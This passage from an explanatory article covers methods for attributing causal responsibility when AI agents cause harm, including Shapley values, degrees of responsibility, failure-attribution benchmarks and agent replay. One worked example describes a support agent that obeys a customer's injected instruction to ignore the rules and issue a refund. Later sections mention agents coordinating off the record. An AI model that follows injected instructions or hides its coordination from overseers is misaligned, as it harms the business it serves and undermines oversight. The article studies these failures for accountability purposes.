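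The directive entered into force in December 2024 and covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Earlier products remain under a directive from 1985, which contains no such presumptions. The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. That proposal would have let courts presume that a defendant's fault had influenced an AI's output, but the claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage. The proposal would therefore not have helped a householder show that the town would otherwise have stayed dry.

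In the dam example, the new presumptions would mainly help claimants in light rain, when they need little help. Opening the gate then only adds floods, so a court could well find the AI defective for doing it, and a flood is the typical result of releasing water needlessly. In heavy rain, opening the gate is usually the right decision, so a claimant would struggle to show any defect. A claimant who relied on complexity would still have to show that a causal link was likely, and the flood rates can't establish that because they fit both river A and river B.

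But if the claimant can prove a defect that matters in heavy rain, for example that the AI ignored a working debris sensor, the court could presume that the defect caused the flood. The manufacturer would then have to show that the town would have flooded anyway. The manufacturer is usually better able than the claimant to show what would have happened, because it decides what the system records. The directive also allows courts to order a manufacturer to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

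## Which agent is responsible when several acted?

Suppose a second dam stands on a stream that joins the river above the town, and another company's AI operates its gate. On a day of light rain, both AIs open their gates, and either release alone would have flooded the town. The town would still have flooded if only one gate had stayed closed, but not if both had. Under the but-for test, therefore, neither AI caused the flood, even though the two together did.

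Let $v(S)$ be 1 if the town floods when only the gates in the set $S$ are open, and 0 if it stays dry. Then $v(\varnothing)=0$ and $v(\{1\})=v(\{2\})=v(\{1,2\})=1$. The but-for effect of AI 1 is $v(\{1,2\})-v(\{2\})=0$, so the town would have gained nothing if that AI alone had acted differently.

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. To calculate it, we open the gates one at a time in every possible order, credit each AI with the change its gate makes, and average over the orders. Whichever gate opens first floods the town and the other adds nothing, so each AI gets half the credit. Shapley values always add up to the total effect, so we can use them to divide a bill.

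Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* defines an agent's degree of responsibility as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent. An agent that didn't cause the outcome has a degree of zero. AI 1 becomes decisive once we close the other gate, so $k=1$ and its degree is one half. The degree measures how close an agent came to being decisive, not its share of the responsibility, so the degrees of several agents can add up to more than one.

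The two measures agree for these gates but often differ in other cases. In the table, removing a voter means switching that vote to the other side.

| Case | But-for effect of each | Shapley value of each | Degree of responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two gates, either one enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two gates, both needed | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Winning voters in a 6–5 vote | 1 | 1/6 | 1 |
| Winning voters in an 11–0 vote | 0 | 1/11 | 1/6 |

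The results also depend on which alternatives we allow. In an example from *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), one voter controls eight votes and another controls three, and both support the winner. The smaller voter has a degree of responsibility of one half, because those three votes would decide the election if the larger voter split the eight votes evenly. If the larger voter can't split them, the three votes never matter, and the smaller voter's Shapley value is zero.

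Chockler and Halpern distinguish responsibility from blame, which also depends on what an agent knew or should have known. An agent's degree of blame is its expected degree of responsibility, judged before it acts. If AI 1 thought the other gate had an even chance of opening, its degree of blame is the average of 1/2 and 1, or 0.75.

### When other agents react

So far, neither AI has responded to the other, but the AI at the second dam might watch the river and open its gate only when the first gate stays shut. The background dynamics include whatever the second AI would do if the first took its default action, just as they include the rain. If the first AI's actual choice leads the second to act differently, that difference is part of the choice's effect. The total effect therefore combines physical consequences with other agents' reactions.

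*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) separates the effect of an agent's action from the effect of how other agents respond to it. In its example, an AI suggests treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and a clinician can override it. The AI suggests treatment C, the clinician accepts it, and the patient dies. If the AI had suggested E, the clinician would have overridden it with D, and the patient would have lived. This doesn't show that E is a better treatment than C, because the patient would have received D.

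The definition compares what happened with two imagined worlds. In the first, the AI suggests E and everyone responds naturally. In the second, the AI does what it really did, but the clinician acts as if it had suggested E. The clinician-specific effect is the difference in outcome between the second world and the real one. In this case, the clinician gives D in the second world and the patient lives, so the whole effect passes through the clinician.

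Triantafyllou and colleagues applied this to failed treatments in a simulator, looking at alternative actions that would have raised the chance of success by at least 80 percentage points. Even with a clinician who trusted the AI fairly strongly, close to 40% of the AI's actions in this group had a clinician-specific effect above 75 points. An investigator who looked only at the total effect would have attributed it to the AI's choice of treatment, when much of it depended on how the clinician reacted.

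The calculation assumes noise monotonicity, which means that the possible values of each variable can be ordered so that a higher draw of the noise never produces a lower value. Data can't refute this assumption, because every decision process of this kind has a causal model that satisfies it. In a test where Triantafyllou and colleagues knew the right answers, assuming the wrong order could make the estimates considerably less accurate.

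The same group extended the method in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024). In one simulated case, the clinician followed the AI's advice to ventilate a patient, and the treatment failed. Giving drugs that raise blood pressure instead would have succeeded with a probability of 0.82. The method attributes 0.374 of that 0.82 to what the AI and the clinician would have done afterwards, and the other 0.446 to the change in the patient's condition. It then divides the 0.374 between the AI and the clinician by Shapley value. Some of the 0.446 may also depend on how the AI and the clinician would have reacted. If a drug works only when the clinician later adjusts the dose, neither the drug nor the adjustment has any effect alone, and the formula assigns the entire effect to the patient's condition.

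*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) assumes that the other agents would have done their best to prevent the harm, rather than predicting how they would react. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. If they had braked, car 1 would have failed to stop 20% of the time and car 2 60% of the time.

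| Cars that don't brake | Chance of a crash |
|---|---|
| Both | 100% |
| Car 1 only | 60% |
| Car 2 only | 20% |
| Neither | 12% |

The Shapley values are

$$\tfrac12(0.6-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.2)=0.64 \quad\text{and}\quad \tfrac12(0.2-0.12)+\tfrac12(1-0.6)=0.24$$

for car 1 and car 2. They add up to 0.88, and nobody is responsible for the other 0.12, because the cars might have crashed even if both had braked. The snow is part of the background here but the other car is not.

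Car 1 bears more responsibility because it was more likely to stop if it braked. This creates an odd incentive to use worn tyres. If car 1's tyres were so worn that it also failed to stop 60% of the time, the same formula would cut its responsibility to 0.32. An investigator should therefore count the choice of tyres as an action too.

### Finding the faulty step in a log

Developers face the same problem when a team of language-model agents fails at a task. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark built from 184 failures of 127 such teams. For each failure, three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step, defined as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

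They then asked GPT-4o to identify the agent and the step from the logs. When it read the whole log at once, it named the right agent 53.5% of the time, compared with about 21% for random guessing. When it read one step at a time, it found the right step 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing. In the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy on steps was close to zero.

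Later methods do better. The method in *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works out which steps relied on which earlier results, then has a language model trace the error backwards. It finds the right agent about 77% of the time. It finds the right step 52% of the time for automatically generated teams and 29% for a team designed by hand. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (October 2026) reported the best step accuracy yet, although it was still well below agent accuracy. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) describes the position of the labelled step as a confounder in such tests, and reports only the improvement over a guess based on position.

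The labels are also uncertain. The experts who labeled Who&When spent about 84 hours on the task and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) describes another benchmark, for which independent annotators' agreement on step labels was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that one failure can have several valid explanations.

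The two dams show why naming a single responsible agent can be inadequate. If we correct only one AI's mistake, the town still floods, so neither mistake is decisive. Zhang and colleagues' definition also adjusts the later steps "to ensure correctness". If that includes correcting the other AI's mistake, the AI that acted first gets all the responsibility.

### Rerunning the agent from one step

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reruns the agent instead of relying on the log. In one example, a customer's message to a support agent contains an instruction to ignore the rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation.

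Shah treats the run as a structural causal model. At each step $k$, the agent has a context $s_k$, containing its instructions and everything that has happened so far. It draws an action $a_k$ from the language model and receives a result $o_k$ from a tool. A scoring rule then judges the outcome $y$. The program tests each step as follows:

1. It keeps all the earlier steps as they were.
2. It has the model choose again at step $k$ from the same context.
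3. It lets the agent continue to the end, and repeats this many times.
4. It compares the share of bad outcomes with the original outcome.

Suppose the model decides to refund 40% of the time in this situation, and the other steps make no difference to that decision.

| Step chosen again | Runs that end in a refund |
|---|---|
| Look up the order | 40% |
| Decide to refund | 40% |
| Issue the refund | 100% |
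| Write the confirmation | 100% |

Repeating the harmless first step seems to prevent 60% of refunds, but only because the agent then also makes the refund decision again. To solve this, Shah picks the point of commitment, which is the latest step at which choosing again still makes a statistically significant difference. Here that step is the decision to refund.

This rule picks a single step even when two are at fault. Suppose two steps each go wrong 40% of the time, independently, and both went wrong in the original run.

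| | Failures if the first step is redrawn | Failures if the second step is redrawn | Step the rule picks | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either mistake is enough | 64% | 100% | First | 0.18 |
| Both mistakes are needed | 16% | 40% | Second | 0.42 |

Shah therefore also calculates Shapley values by keeping different combinations of steps fixed and redrawing the rest. In a test on an artificial process that failed only if two steps both went wrong, the method gave those steps values of 0.44 and 0.45, close to the correct value of 0.455 for each.

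This method treats whatever the model usually does as the default action, so it can miss habitual mistakes. If the model obeyed the customer's instruction 99% of the time, having it choose again would rarely prevent the refund, and no step would stand out. Shah's program can also replace the customer's message or switch to another model, and either change could reveal the problem.

### Taking duties into account

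Some agents have the job of catching other agents' mistakes. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, combine causal analysis with a list of each agent's duties. Agents sign their messages and cite the earlier messages they acted on, and a sealed record makes later tampering detectable. After an incident, the program rules out commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It then uses Halpern's modified definition of actual causation to find a smallest set of causes $X$, with some other set $W$ held at its actual values. Each cause gets the grade

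$$\frac{1}{|X|+|W|},$$

and the program reruns the incident to confirm the result. For the two dams, $X$ contains both open gates and $W$ is empty, so each AI gets one half. An agent is culpable only if it was a cause and also broke one of its duties.

Du and Chen measure a method's responsibility error by adding up the differences between the grades it reports and the true grades. If two agents should each get one half and the method gives both zero, the error is 1. They tested the methods on a team of language-model agents solving school maths problems, and on CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot accidents with patterns taken from 42 public accident records. The simulated column shows the average over five patterns.

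| Method | Error, maths team | Error, simulated accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita without duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Language model reading the whole log | 0.589 | 0.303 |

The comparison favours Audita because the true grades take duties into account and the other methods don't. Without its list of duties, Audita does no better on the maths team than changing one step at a time. Its perfect score on the simulated accidents mostly shows that it correctly calculates the grades the benchmark uses. On the logs from Who&When, which nobody can rerun, Audita had no clear advantage over language models reading the logs.

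The paper's other results are more informative. In 138 of the maths team's 145 failures, a solver made a mistake and another agent failed in its duty to combine the answers properly, so naming one culprit would have been wrong. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty, the findings on culpability changed in about 70% of cases. They also simulated 300 accidents that were nobody's fault. The language models named a culprit every time, although they could answer "none", while Audita never named one.

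In another test, a malicious agent did harm only when it received a message from an innocent one. This made the innocent agent a but-for cause of the harm in all 600 simulated incidents. Audita never found the innocent agent culpable, because it had broken no duty.

### Harm spread across interchangeable agents

An organisation might try to avoid responsibility by dividing a harmful act among agents that can stand in for one another, so that removing any one of them changes nothing. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, call this attribution laundering. To detect it, they compare the effect of removing all the agents with the effects of removing them one at a time. If $\Delta(S)$ is the fall in the probability of harm when we remove the agents in $S$, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all agents, their synergy residual is

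$$\rho=\frac{\Delta(\mathcal{A})-\sum_{a\in\mathcal{A}}\Delta(\{a\})}{\Delta(\mathcal{A})}.$$

| Case | Effect of removing all | Sum of separate effects | Synergy residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents, either one enough | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One agent acting alone | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Two agents, both needed | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| One planner directing two agents, either one enough | 1 | 1 | 0 |

A residual near 1 means that the combination produced the harm and no single agent was decisive. When a planner directs redundant agents, its effect hides their redundancy, so the residual is the same as for one agent acting alone. Sardianos and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has studied the measure on such mixed cases. HANSARD is a proposed design, not a working system. A high residual doesn't prove bad intent, since engineers often duplicate agents for reliability.

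Sardianos and colleagues use the same definition of cause as Audita. Under this definition, neither open gate is a cause by itself, and they conclude that the degree of responsibility $1/(k+1)$ no longer applies. Audita treats the two gates as one joint cause and so assigns each a responsibility of one half.

To calculate Shapley values, we must also choose whether to treat agents or companies as the players. Suppose one company runs nine of ten interchangeable agents and another company runs the tenth. The first company's share is nine tenths if each agent is a player, but one half if each company is.

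### Where reruns fail

All these methods depend on a reasonably complete record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination off the record, 15.7% of the responsibility went undetected, although no agent was assigned too much. Numbering the messages can reveal that somebody deleted one, but not that agents communicated somewhere else. When several organisations are involved, each may hold only part of the record. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) warn that interactions between agents can cause failures that no single organisation's controls can address.

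Language models also give different outputs from the same input. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) describes an experiment that removed one action from a web agent's options and reran the task. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time. Some of that difference may be chance. An investigator can measure how much by also rerunning the task with the original action, as a placebo. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) mentions a method that does this, called ReplayRCA.

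Suppose the agent fails in 70% of reruns with the original action and in 40% with a different one. The effect is 30 percentage points. An investigator who compared the 40% with only the original run, which failed, would get 60. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) criticises several methods that rebuild a model's state from text and assume the result is exact, without a check such as rerunning the original action. More reruns reduce random error, but *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026) points out that averaging generally can't remove systematic error.

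Even with a placebo, reruns measure only an average effect from that step onwards, because each one involves new random choices. If runs fail 70% of the time with the original action and 40% with a replacement, Tian and Pearl's bounds put the probability of necessity, the chance that the original failed run would have succeeded with the replacement, between 43% and 86%. Using the same random numbers in each rerun would help, and Shah found that a model running locally with a fixed seed can repeat a run exactly. But changing an action also changes the text the model works from, which makes it hard to keep later random choices comparable.

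Outside services also make reruns difficult, because a bank can't repeat last Tuesday's transactions. Shah's demonstrations use simulated tools, and HANSARD would give the agent the replies recorded in the original run. If a different action leads the agent to send a new request, there is no recorded reply, and somebody has to decide what the service would have returned. A company that provides a model over the internet may also update it without notice. If the update prevents a valid rerun, Sardianos and colleagues recommend making no causal claim.

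Some harms have no decisive step. Audita requires an event that happens at a particular time, so Du and Chen exclude harm that builds up gradually. Suppose 50 farms use AI systems to irrigate their fields, and each lowers the river by 2 cm, for a total of 100 cm. An investigator could create an event by choosing a threshold. If harm means a fall of more than 98 cm, every farm is decisive and has a degree of responsibility of 1. If it means a fall of more than 60 cm, no farm is decisive, and each has a degree of 1/20, because 19 others would have to stop before one more farm stopping would prevent the harm. The Shapley value is 1/50 in both cases. The investigator should therefore report the 2 cm that each farm contributed, and justify any threshold by the damage that begins at that level.
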